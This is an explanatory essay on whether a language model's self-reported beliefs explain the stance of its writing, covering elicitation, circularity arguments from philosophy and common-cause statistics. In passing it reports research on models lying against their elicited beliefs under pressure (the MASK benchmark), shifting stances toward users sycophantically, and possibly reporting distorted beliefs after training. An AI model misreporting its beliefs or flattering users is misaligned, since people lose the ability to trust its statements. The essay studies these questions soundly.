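# Explaining a language model's writing by its self-reported beliefs

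## What is measured when a model scores its own beliefs?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Researchers who want to know why a model writes what it writes often begin by asking it what it believes. They give it a claim, such as "the government should cap rents", and ask it to rate how strongly it agrees. If the rating matches the position the model takes in its essays or advice, they tend to conclude that the model writes as it does because of what it believes. Whether this conclusion is justified depends on what the rating measures, and so on how the model produces it.

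### How a model produces a rating

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. In the book's toy example with four words, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same. At 0.1 the probability of "all" rises to 0.95, and close to zero the model gives practically the same text every time.

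A model produces a rating the same way it produces other text. When a prompt ends with a request for a number from 1 to 5, the model assigns a probability to each digit. Suppose it puts 0.1 on 3, 0.6 on 4 and 0.3 on 5. A single request will most often return a 4, and the average over many requests will settle near 4.2. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave each model every questionnaire item 30 times. For the seven models that expose their probabilities, the average of the 30 answers agreed almost perfectly with the average computed directly from the probabilities. A self-rating therefore measures which digit the model tends to produce after a particular prompt. Explaining what inside the model sets those probabilities is a separate and harder problem.

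The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next word across a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and adjust its weights (the internal numbers that determine its predictions) so that the correct word becomes more probable. They then train it on instructions paired with good responses, and after that on pairs of responses that people have ranked. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) compares how two versions of one small model respond to a message about feeling overwhelmed at work. The version that was only pretrained continues the text, because it hasn't been trained to treat the message as one side of a conversation. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes the later training as refining a character, "the Assistant", that a pretrained model can already portray. If a company rewards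 the Assistant for sounding balanced, that may well affect both its self-ratings and its essays.

A model's weights don't change after training. A prompt changes only the context, which is the text the model is given, and the internal activity that text produces, so nothing carries over to a new conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, calls the service "stateless" because the developer sends the whole conversation again with every request. A feature in testing stores a conversation until five minutes after the last request. The developer guide for Kimi, a Chinese model, gives an example in which a user states their age as 27 in one request and the model doesn't have that information in the next. Consumer chatbots can carry notes from one conversation to another, so researchers usually work with that feature off.

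Researchers can ask a model for a rating in one conversation and an article in another, and be sure that the model did not look back at its rating while writing. Psychologists cannot be sure of this with human subjects, who may remember their ratings. The model's two conversations still share the same weights and any wording the researcher used in both prompts.

### The standard procedure

The measurement starts with a set of claims. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) took its claims from national election surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, covering ten contentious topics. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) used 4,600 posts on X by about 200 politicians from ruling and opposition blocs in 23 countries. Survey sentences are clean and easy to compare, while posts are closer to what people say online but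 can include slang and lack context.

The next step is to collect the rating, and *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, offers several methods. A researcher can read off the probabilities of the answer options, force the reply into a fixed format, or let the model answer freely and classify the answer afterwards. The rating can be a probability between 0 and 1, which suits claims that will turn out true or false, or a point on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which suits claims about what a government ought to do.

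The wording of a question can change the position a model reports. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues replaced one side's vocabulary with the other's, such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", models with downloadable weights changed sides in 16.9% of the matched pairs, and closed commercial models in 4.2%. Researchers respond by asking several times in different words. Osman and colleagues asked five multiple-choice questions about each post, covering alignment, favorability, compatibility, agreement and support. If the answers vary, the model may have no steady position to report. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that such variation can reflect poor understanding of the question rather than political bias.

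Some models decline to answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found refusal rates on abortion of 7% for the GPT model, 92% for Claude and 100% for Google's Gemma. The researcher must then drop the refusals or assign them a score, and this choice can change the result considerably. The audit estimated how far each model's stance moved towards the user's side. For DeepSeek on abortion, the estimate was 1.53 when refusals were dropped and 0.36 when each refusal was scored as a 5.

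The model then writes about the same subjects in a fresh conversation. Osman and colleagues asked for a reply to the politician and, separately, for a comment to accompany a quotation of the post. The request must not tell the model which side to take, because a prompt for an article *against* rent control would mostly measure whether the model follows instructions.

A person or a model must then read each text and score the position it takes. With thousands of texts, researchers usually use another language model, known as a judge. Osman and colleagues used Gemma-3-27B, and human annotators who checked a sample agreed with its label for 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 quote comments. Judges have their own leanings, so *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) used three, from developers in China, the European Union and the United States. The texts may also take no side. *Issue Bias in Generative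 AI Writing Assistance* (2026) studied 107 issues in the Swedish election and found that most of the GPT model's texts were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of them. If all the texts are scored as neutral, the scores don't vary, so a researcher can't correlate them with anything.

The last step is to compare ratings with stance scores. Osman and colleagues counted how often the labels agreed. Others compute a correlation, and what it measures depends on whether they compute it across models or across claims. Contreras computed it across 25 models to test whether the models that describe themselves as cautious are the ones that readers find cautious. A correlation across claims within a single model tests whether the model writes more favorably about the claims it rates higher.

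The discussion from here on uses an invented example of the second design. A model rates 20 policy claims from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), each in its own conversation. In 20 other conversations, it writes one article on the subject of each claim, with no instruction about which side to take. A judge that sees only the article scores its stance from −3 (firmly against the claim) to +3 (firmly for it). The ratings correlate with the stance scores at 0.90.

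### Stated belief, written stance and belief state

The example contains two sets of measurements, both of text. The **stated belief** is the number the model gives when asked, such as a 6 for rent control. The **written stance** is the position the judge assigns to the article, such as +2. Nobody has measured any belief underlying the two. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* calls its results "textual direction" because a text that favors a proposition need not come from any general ideology.

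The **belief state** is whatever inside the model, if anything, functions as a belief and shapes both its reports and its other outputs. What would qualify is a philosophical question discussed later. People who say that a model's beliefs explain its articles need to mean this state. The score of 6 itself can't explain the articles, because it is in a separate conversation and the model never saw it while writing.

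A model's stated belief is easy to confuse with its belief state, because people who say they believe something usually do. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by using one symbol for the probability that a researcher elicits from the model and another for the probability that governs its decisions. They allow that the elicited probability may be "simply an individual text output disconnected from any other output", and they note that later training could teach a model to report distorted probabilities. Whether the two probabilities match therefore has to be tested.

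Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat any single answer as a noisy measurement of a hidden quantity, much as one exam mark is a noisy measurement of what a student knows. They ask the model 16 different questions about each case and infer the hidden quantity from all the answers. On this view, a rating of 6 is evidence about the model's belief state, and further evidence might change the estimate of that state.

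Even a perfectly steady answer may not fully describe a model's belief. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares a model that has read a record of 64 observations with one that has read only a summary of the counts. An ideal reasoner would hold the same belief in both cases and update it equally on new evidence. But in models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary had as much influence as a few dozen written-out observations, whether it reported 8 observations or 64. Two models can thus give the same number now but different numbers after seeing the same new evidence.

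### Correlation, prediction and explanation

A correlation coefficient, written *r*, runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. For each of the 20 claims, the calculation subtracts the average rating from the claim's rating and the average stance score from its stance score, then multiplies the two differences. It adds up the 20 results and, to remove the units, divides the total by the square root of the two sums of squared differences multiplied together. A claim pushes *r* up if its two numbers are both above average or both below, and pulls it down if one is above and the other below.

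At a correlation of 0.90, the points lie close to a line, which captures 81% of the variation in stance (0.90 squared). *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a weaker correlation, *r* = 0.626, between model judges and human raters on 100 political texts. The paper interprets this as agreement on the overall trend with room for substantial disagreement about individual texts.

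The coefficient *r* does not measure the overall level of the stances or how strong they are. Suppose three claims have ratings of 1, 4 and 7, and the articles about them score +1, +1.5 and +2. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model has written in favor of a claim with which it "strongly disagrees". Strength is measured by the slope of the line, which is how far the stance moves for each step in the rating. *Belief Engine* (2026) assigned stances to a model and had a judge score the resulting texts on the same scale. It found strong correlations and slopes between 0.849 and 0.985, so the texts followed the assigned stances closely but expressed them slightly less strongly. *r* is also the same whether the ratings are used to predict the articles or the articles to predict the ratings.

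The invented result does allow prediction, since anyone who knows the model's rating for a twenty-first claim of the same kind can make a good guess at the article. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a textbook for actuaries, follows the statistician Galit Shmueli in separating prediction from explanation. Predictive modeling may use any method that forecasts new observations, while explanatory modeling looks for the causal relationships behind them. One can predict every figure on a receipt from its carbon copy, but the copy doesn't explain the figures, because the same pen strokes made both. To explain the articles by a belief, one has to show that something in the model produces them and that changing it would change the articles.

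Wilder, in separate work on the psychology of language models, adds that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. The word "belief" applies only if the predictions rely on a process that combines what the system takes to be true with what it is trying to do.

### Why people want such explanations

People routinely explain each other's behavior by their beliefs, and this mostly works. If it also worked for models, the most immediate use would be to tell users why a model answered as it did. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat each question as a burden on the patient. These faults need different fixes, and a trustworthy report of the agent's beliefs would help a developer tell which one is present.

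Auditors of political slant have a more practical reason to ask a model about its beliefs. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states the company's view that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Nobody can read everything a chatbot writes, so a short questionnaire would save auditors a lot of work if the model's ratings reliably predicted the slant of its writing.

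Whether a model that makes a false statement is lying or mistaken depends on what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test meant to separate honesty from accuracy, which many earlier tests conflated. The test elicits a model's beliefs and then checks whether the model contradicts them under pressure. If the elicited answer does not reflect a belief, the contradiction shows only that two outputs disagree, which is not enough to establish that the model lied.

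All these uses treat the rating as evidence of something behind the text. But the rating is itself an output of the same weights that produced the articles, so it is unclear what a researcher has explained by attributing the articles to the belief it reports.

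## When is it circular to explain behaviour by belief?

A researcher who says that a model argues for rent control because it believes in rent control may only be repeating the fact that needs explaining. Philosophers call this a "dormitive virtue" explanation, after a scene in Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). In the scene, doctors admit a candidate to their profession after he explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, a power to make the senses drowsy.

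Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the candidate's answer. The most common complaint that Taylor discusses in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* is circularity. If "opium has a dormitive virtue" means only that opium regularly puts people to sleep, the candidate has explained a fact by itself. He could avoid the circularity by replying that the virtue is a real thing in the opium, distinct from the regularity, but then he knows nothing about it except that it makes people sleep. Other critics object that the answer stands in for a mechanism that a chemist ought to describe.

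The answer still has some use because, as Taylor points out, it directs attention to the opium and away from the sleepers and their surroundings. Similarly, a researcher who had suspected that the wording of the request produced the favorable articles learns from "this model leans towards rent control" that their source is in the model. She doesn't learn whether the lean comes from a belief about rents, a habit of siding with tenants or the mix of articles in the training text.

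### Beliefs and traits as tendencies

Gilbert Ryle defended explanations of roughly the candidate's type in *The Concept of Mind* (Ryle, 1949), where he distinguished two senses of "because". A glass broke because a stone hit it, and it also broke because it was brittle. The stone's impact is an event that caused the breakage. Brittleness is a general fact about the glass, that it will shatter if something strikes it sharply. Ryle thought that motives explain actions the way brittleness explains breaking. A man who boasts from vanity is doing what he generally does when he sees a chance to win admiration, and he needn't feel a pang of vanity first.

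Ryle treated belief similarly. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so, agree when others say so, skate warily, shudder and imagine accidents. On this view the belief is the tendency to do all these things, and there is no need to look for anything further behind them. Ryle called statements about such tendencies "inference tickets" because they let us infer one piece of behavior from another (Alvarez 2015, *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*). An onlooker who hears the skater's warning can predict wary skating, and that prediction might fail, whereas the dormitive virtue lets one predict only more sleep.

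A tendency is also more than a summary of past behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions notes that an object can have a disposition without ever displaying it, as a fragile glass may never break. Ryle's critics asked what distinguishes a fragile glass from a tough one when nobody has struck either. One of them, David Armstrong, argued that the glass must have an underlying structure responsible for its breaking. In a language model, the belief state would correspond to that structure. Whether a tendency could count as a belief without such a state is a separate question.

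Personality psychologists have had a similar argument about traits. Boag (2011), in *Explanation in personality psychology*, gives the example of someone who claims that one factory makes more goods than another because it is more productive. He borrows the term "verbal magic" for naming a kind of event and then using the name as if it explained the event. A psychologist who sees a woman talk a lot at parties, calls her extraverted and then says she talks because she is extraverted may be doing this. "Extraverted" may simply redescribe the talking, and a cause has to be distinct from its effect. If the psychologist also infers the trait from the talking, the talking will always seem to confirm it, and the same method could "discover" a drive behind any behaviour. *Evolutionary and differential psychology* makes the same complaint about the five-factor model, the most widely used list of traits,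 because researchers assemble its broad traits from the behaviours they then use the traits to explain.

Two papers defend the use of traits to explain behaviour. *Global traits are not vacuous* accepts the charge of circularity for narrow traits tied to a particular context but rejects it for broad ones, because a broad trait has implications that could turn out to be wrong. *Resurrecting the explanatory status of traits* challenges the assumption that a trait must reduce to something material before it can explain anything.

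The point about breadth also applies to language models. "The model tends to write in favor of rent control" covers one kind of output, while "The model believes that rent control helps tenants" has implications for its advice, its forecasts and its reading of new studies, and any of those implications could turn out to be false. But breadth alone doesn't make the belief a cause, since a broad summary of behavior can also yield predictions that could easily be false.

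### Three kinds of circularity

The dispute about traits mixes several faults that have different remedies. All of them could affect the invented study of 20 policy claims.

An explanation is conceptually circular when it explains a behavior by a belief and defines that belief as the tendency to behave that way. For example, a researcher might say that a model writes in favor of rent control because it believes in rent control, but mean by "believes" only that the model tends to write in favor of it. More data won't fix this, because the problem is in the researcher's definition of "believes", which has to change.

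Explaining behaviour by a belief is evidentially circular when that behaviour is the only evidence for the belief. For example, a researcher reads a model's article supporting rent control, infers that the model believes in rent control, and cites the belief to explain the article. This explanation could still be true. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever, and then explains the fever by the infection, is often right. But she can't tell from the fever whether the cause was an infection or heatstroke, so she needs a blood test to find out.

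Measurement circularity occurs when belief and text match because the same model, wording or scorer produced both measurements. For instance, a model may rate rent control at 6 and write an article that scores +2 because the words "rent control" in both prompts lead it to use approving language. This fault is easy to miss because the researcher has two sets of numbers, which look like independent evidence.

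Psychologists run a similar risk when they study people. In *Personality Reported*, Shchebetenko discusses studies that measure momentary extraversion by asking people how talkative or bold they are right now. Psychologists had already assigned those adjectives to the trait of extraversion, so the ratings can't independently show that people's behaviour groups together in the same way. A count of how often someone speaks would be better evidence.

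### Can a reason be a cause?

In the 1950s and early 1960s, many philosophers held that reasons cannot cause actions. If they were right, an explanation that treats beliefs as causes would fail even if it avoided the three faults. Their main argument, the logical connection argument, was that a cause must be, in A. I. Melden's phrase, "logically distinct from the alleged effect", and a reason is not logically distinct from the action it explains. For example, when a driver raises an arm to signal, giving the reason redescribes the arm-raising as signaling. The same argument would apply to a model that writes in favor of capping rents because it believes that rents should be capped.

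Donald Davidson replied in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). He argued that causation relates events however they are described, whereas logical connections depend on the descriptions. If A caused B, then "the cause of B" correctly describes A, and "the cause of B caused B" is true by definition, but A still caused B. In lecture notes on Davidson's paper, Speaks (2004) gives the example of a patient's pain, which can be described as "the event caused by the dentist's drilling". The description mentions the drilling, but the drilling and the pain are still two events.

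By Davidson's reasoning, Molière's candidate tells the doctors something true, though very little, if opium contains a substance that puts people to sleep and "dormitive virtue" refers to that substance by its effect. Davidson similarly held that it is not quite empty to say a lump dissolved because it was soluble, but that it would be far more interesting to cite a crystal structure that experiments had linked to dissolving. He thought we learn more from being told that someone has a desire than from being told that something is soluble. He took solubility to be defined by a single test, whereas a desire also shows itself in feelings and in actions other than the one it explains.

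The reply assumes that the model's belief and its writing are two separate things. It shows that a shared description doesn't rule out a causal link between them, but not that the model has a belief state. If there are only the articles and a habit of producing such articles, describing them differently won't supply a cause.

In the same paper, Davidson also points out that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. He imagines someone who is poisoning a man called Charles and wants both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way. Each motive fits the act equally well, and the poisoner may be wrong about which one produced it. Davidson argues that we can't make sense of "because" in "he did it because he wanted to spare Charles pain" unless the wanting was a cause. The 2002 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action described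 the causal view as dominant. Critics of the view include Hieronymi (2011), who argues in *Reasons for Action* that Davidson's answer has caused confusion about the agent's own reasons.

Suppose the model in the example does have a belief state in favor of rent control. Its article may still favor rent control only because most articles of that type in its training text did, in which case it would have written the same article without the belief. The belief then doesn't explain the article, even though the rating of 6 is accurate and matches the stance score of +2. More matching pairs of ratings and scores don't show that the belief explains the writing unless something rules out the training text as the reason for the match.

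### Four conditions for a non-circular explanation

These arguments suggest four conditions for explaining a model's articles by its beliefs. The belief must be distinct from the articles, it must be identifiable from other evidence, it must predict something further, and changing it must change the articles. The invented study, with its correlation of 0.90, can meet at most the first two conditions.

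Boag and Melden both require a belief to be distinct from the behaviour it explains. A researcher meets this requirement if, by the model's belief about rents, she means a state that the model would have even if nobody asked for an article, but not if she means the pattern in the articles. Her data can't settle which she means, so she has to say. Pointing to the rating doesn't meet the requirement, because the rating is distinct from the article but isn't the belief.

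The study does somewhat better at providing other evidence of the belief. The 20 ratings come from conversations that contain no articles, so the researcher isn't inferring the belief from the text she wants to explain. But she has asked only one kind of question, and she may have named the policy in the same words in both prompts. She could ask instead whether tenants would be better off if landlords could raise rents by only 2% a year, without using the phrase "rent control", and have a judge from another developer score the articles. If the answers still matched the articles, shared wording and shared scoring would be less plausible explanations for the match.

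Ryle's skater example is more informative than the dormitive virtue because it supports further predictions. Predicting the stance of a twenty-first article from the corresponding rating is a weak test, because any lean that affects both ratings and articles would make the prediction succeed. A better test would use a different kind of task. For example, if a model believes rent caps help tenants, it should, other things being equal, include one when a user asks it to draft a plan for helping tenants in an expensive city. The study has no data from such tasks.

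A new prediction is also more useful if rival accounts don't make it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) sets this standard for models that researchers use to explain human decisions. Tests of accuracy and plausibility would not distinguish a system that found the actual reason for a person's choice from one that predicted the choice correctly and then attached a plausible reason. For the 20 claims, one rival account is that the model merely likes the phrase "rent control", which gives no reason to expect a rent cap in a plan where nobody has used the phrase. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) raises a subtler rival: a model might *accept* a claim, treating it as good enough to act on for the moment, without believing it. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes and belief is supposed not to,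 so a researcher could vary the stakes and see whether the model's position holds.

The last condition comes from the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must affect Y only through X and must not be correlated with other causes of Y. On this account, an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. Taylor notes that the account might allow opium to explain why a particular person fell asleep, since taking the drug made a difference.

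It is hard to intervene on a model's belief in this sense. Changing the recorded rating from 6 to 2 doesn't affect the article. Telling the model in the prompt that it opposes rent control will probably change the article, but perhaps only because the model is following instructions, not because its belief changed. The researcher needs to change the model's internal state without changing the request. One way to try this is steering, adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activity while it runs. Nobody intervened in the invented study, so its correlation of 0.90 doesn't show how changing the belief would affect the article.

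Two of these conditions, distinctness and the effect of a change, concern whether the explanation is true, while the other two concern whether anyone has good grounds for accepting it. The difference matters for one-off cases. Alvarez repeats Elizabeth Anscombe's objection to Ryle that a man can boast from vanity once in his life without being a vain man. Similarly, a belief that affected only one article could still be the true explanation of that article, though a researcher would have a hard time finding out.

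Even a belief that meets all four conditions may not be the *reason* for the output. Speaks quotes a later example of Davidson's about a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that he lets go. His desire and belief caused him to let go, and without them he would have held on, but they weren't his reason for letting go. Philosophers usually add that the belief must cause the action "in the right way", but they have found it hard to say what the right way is. An auditor who only wants to predict and correct a model's slant can perhaps ignore this problem, but someone who wants to know whether the model was lying can't ignore it.

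### Does a shared source make the explanation circular?

The skater's belief shows in speech, movement and a shudder, while a chatbot's beliefs show mostly in text. The same weights produce both the chatbot's rating and its article, and some would say this alone makes the explanation circular.

There is a reasonable case for that view. Training that rewards a model for sounding sympathetic to tenants may make both a rating of 6 and a favorable paragraph more likely, whether or not the model has any belief about what rent control does. Asking for a rating is then much like asking for a very short article. Friedman and Duede count a model's descriptions of its own activity as textual behavior, like everything else it writes, and add that these descriptions are often misleading. On this view, the researcher's 20 ratings and 20 articles are 40 samples of one behavior, and the researcher has no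 other evidence of a belief.

But human reports are behavior too. Shchebetenko points out that filling in a personality questionnaire is something people do on a particular occasion. Their answers express how they see themselves, which may depend on a few vivid memories or on the people they compare themselves with, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how they regularly act. People can also be badly wrong about their reasons. Wang cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. Yet personality questionnaires do predict health, relationships and success at work. The skater's warning and careful steps come from one brain, and if a common source were enough to make an explanation circular, nobody could explain what people do by the beliefs they profess.

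If a belief state shapes the article and the model reports that state accurately, then the article and the rating must have a common source. They would also have one if a shared bias towards certain words produced both. Finding a common source therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. A researcher needs a situation in which the two explanations lead to different predictions, such as the plan for tenants that never mentions "rent control".

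Researchers can check a person's reports more easily than a model's. Psychologists can compare a questionnaire with evidence that isn't a report, such as recordings of how often someone speaks. A model that only writes text offers less to compare than one that works as an agent. Friedman and Duede count tool use as non-textual behavior, and running a search or sending an email is a little closer to skating warily on ice one believes is thin, though the same weights still produce both the actions and the reports. This shared source makes independent evidence harder to get from a model than from a person, but it doesn't make the explanation circular. The more the rating task and the writing task have in common, the more the 40 outputs count as samples of one behavior.

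## What can a high correlation between stated beliefs and written text show?

In the invented study of 20 policy claims, the model never sees its ratings while it writes, so neither the ratings nor the articles can cause the other. Even if the model writes what it believes, its ratings and articles match only because one belief state shapes both. People who attribute the articles to a belief and people who attribute them to a bias therefore both propose a shared cause and expect a correlation of 0.90, but they disagree about what that cause is.

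The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this kind of reasoning into a general principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the principle holds that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. Taking that cause into account removes the correlation. For example, a falling barometer often precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure produces both. Once a forecaster knows that the pressure has dropped, the barometer reading doesn't help predict the storm, and a broken barometer that fails to fall doesn't make the storm less likely.

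Reichenbach's common cause principle doesn't identify the cause, and it applies to patterns more than to single cases. In Reichenbach's example, the leading man and leading lady of a touring theater company each fall ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights. Instead, both are ill on 7.3% of nights, because they sometimes share tainted food. When both are ill, the probability that they ate tainted food is still only about 88%, since each also falls ill for other reasons. Similarly, a belief could account for the overall match between ratings and articles without having caused the article on rent control.

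### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Let *Z* stand for whatever the ratings and the articles share. To get rid of the units, suppose the researcher has standardized every quantity, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then:

rating = *a* × *Z* + error in the rating

stance = *b* × *Z* + error in the stance

*a* and *b* measure how closely each output follows *Z*. The errors are everything else that affects an output, such as the random draw of a digit. For standardized quantities, the correlation is the average of rating times stance. Multiplying out the two lines gives four terms. Three contain an error and average to zero if the errors are unrelated to *Z* and to each other. The fourth averages to *ab*, because the average of *Z* squared is 1. So *r* = *ab*, and if *a* and *b* are both 0.95, *r* is about 0.90.

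The calculation is the same whether *Z* is a belief about what a policy does, the policy's popularity in the training text or the pleasantness of its name. The correlation does limit how noisy the outputs can be. Neither *a* nor *b* can exceed 1, so a correlation of 0.90 requires both to be at least 0.90, and *Z* must account for at least 81% of the variation in each output. The ratings are therefore not mostly random numbers, at least for this model and these claims.

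A third measurement makes the formula testable. If a single factor affects three measures in the same direction, the correlation between any two can't be lower than the product of the other two correlations. Contreras applied this to models' ratings of their own behavior and to the scores that people and other models gave that behavior. On "responsiveness", roughly how well a model adapts to the user, the model judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with the self-ratings and at 0.59 with the human scores. A single factor would therefore require a correlation of at least about 0.31 between self-ratings and human scores, but it was 0.18. Some influence may affect both the self-ratings and the model judges' scores but not the human scores, though with only 25 models the shortfall could be chance.

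### Five sources of a match

At least five things could be *Z*, and several may act at once. One is a single belief state. For example, the model represents rent control as good policy, and this state both raises the rating and makes the article more favorable. People usually mean this when they say that a model writes what it believes.

Training can also produce a match by teaching a model its survey answers and its writing separately. The training text contains both survey answers and opinion articles, which will often lean the same way because the same public wrote them. A model could learn to reproduce each kind of text without any internal state that serves both. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) uses the term "common-cause coupling" when a stable state of the model shapes both self-report and behavior, which could mean one belief or two separately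 learned patterns. One of the paper's results looks more like two patterns, because a single belief would probably move both outputs in the same direction. In a test of implicit bias, models gave *more* stereotyped answers under the settings where they reported a stronger intention to categorize people without bias. The correlation was −0.66 even in separate conversations.

A high correlation could also come from general agreement about the claims. Almost everyone prefers free school meals to a tax on bread. If the 20 claims range from popular to unpopular, almost any model's ratings will correlate with almost any model's articles. Models also seem to lean the same way on many subjects. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) estimated models' biases on pairs of opposing opinions and found that models tended to share them, more strongly within a family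 such as Google's Gemma. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and found that accurate models and models from the same developer were especially likely to pick the same wrong answer.

Such agreement is hard to measure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so the shared outcome can make errors correlate even when the forecasts are independent. Two forecasters who guessed independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors that correlate at about 0.86 if half the events happened. Better evidence of agreement in Spiro's data is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7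 to 14 percentage points on average.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) avoids the problem by counting errors only on false claims, where the right answer is always the same. It reads the verdicts of 15 models from their internal activity. Using its simpler reading method, it reports that errors correlated at 0.36 between two models of the same family and at 0.26 between models of different families. Models therefore share some errors on factual claims, but far from all. A researcher also cannot tell from two models' agreement whether both are right or both are wrong.

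Within one conversation, earlier text can influence later text. A model that has just answered "6" for rent control still has that answer in its context when it starts the article, and may write something that fits it. Kocielnik and colleagues call this "within-session context priming". In their test of sycophancy, self-reports and behavior correlated at 0.47 within a conversation and at −0.07 across separate ones. Longer conversations can substantially change both stated beliefs and behavior. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate each other. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7% of cases and its choice of action in 40.6%. A researcher who takes both measurements at the end of such a conversation may find a match that the conversation created. The invented study rules this out by using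 separate conversations.

The correlation may also come from how it was measured, if the two prompts share wording or the same model rates the claims and scores the articles. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reexamined a finding that different models respond to open-ended requests in very similar ways. The original baseline was responses to unrelated prompts, and much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt, although some remained under a stricter comparison. A researcher who names "rent control" in both prompts should likewise expect some correlation whatever the model believes.

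These sources can overlap. For example, general agreement may explain why the correlation is so high, but it could affect the stated beliefs and the written text through one belief state or by two separate routes. Still, the expected results of four checks differ depending on the source.

| Source of the match | Separate conversations | Outside observer | Independent scoring and wording | Targeted change of the belief |
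|---|---|---|---|---|
| One belief state | Match remains | Own report predicts better, unless the observer shares the belief | Match remains | Ratings and articles both move |
| Two routes from the same training | Match remains | Own report predicts better where the model's training was unusual | Match remains | Ratings can move without the articles |
| General agreement about the claims | Match remains | Observer predicts about as well | Match remains | No definite prediction |
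| Earlier text in the conversation | Match disappears | Own report predicts better within that conversation | Match remains | Editing the earlier text moves the article, even if the belief stays the same |
| Shared scorer or wording | Match remains | Observer who gets the same wording predicts about as well | Match shrinks | Changing the wording or the scorer moves the scores; changing the belief need not |

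The rows for one belief state and for two routes differ clearly only in the last column. A researcher who only collects more ratings and articles can't tell these two accounts apart, however high the correlation.

### How much does the model's own report add?

Suppose a second model, from another developer, rates the same 20 claims. The first model's ratings correlate with its own articles at 0.90. The second model's ratings correlate with those same articles at 0.88, and the two sets of ratings correlate with each other at 0.95. The second model's ratings therefore predict the articles almost as well as the first model's do, even though the second model had no part in writing them.

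A partial correlation measures what the first model's ratings add. It removes from both the ratings and the stance scores whatever the second model's ratings predict, and then correlates what is left:

(0.90 − 0.88 × 0.95) / √((1 − 0.88²) × (1 − 0.95²)) ≈ 0.43

The second model's ratings account for about 77% of the variation in stance. The first model's own ratings account for about 19% of the remaining 23%, which raises the total only to about 82%. With only 20 claims, even this gain is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.74.

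The gain may also not be specific to the first model. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated a summer in which hot days increase both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature brought this down to −0.02, as it should. But when they controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, a correlation of 0.33 remained. They found a spurious link of this kind in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

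The second model's ratings may be a similarly noisy measure of a view of the 20 claims that models generally share. This common view alone could produce all three correlations if the first model's ratings correlated with it at 0.986, the second model's at 0.964 and the articles at 0.913, because multiplying any two of these numbers gives the corresponding correlation. The first model would then have no relevant belief of its own, and its ratings would add something only because they were slightly less noisy than the second model's. Collecting more claims wouldn't solve the problem, because, as Westfall and Yarkoni show, a larger sample makes a spurious remainder more likely to be mistaken for a real one. Averaging the ratings of several other models would help, because the average measures the common view more accurately.

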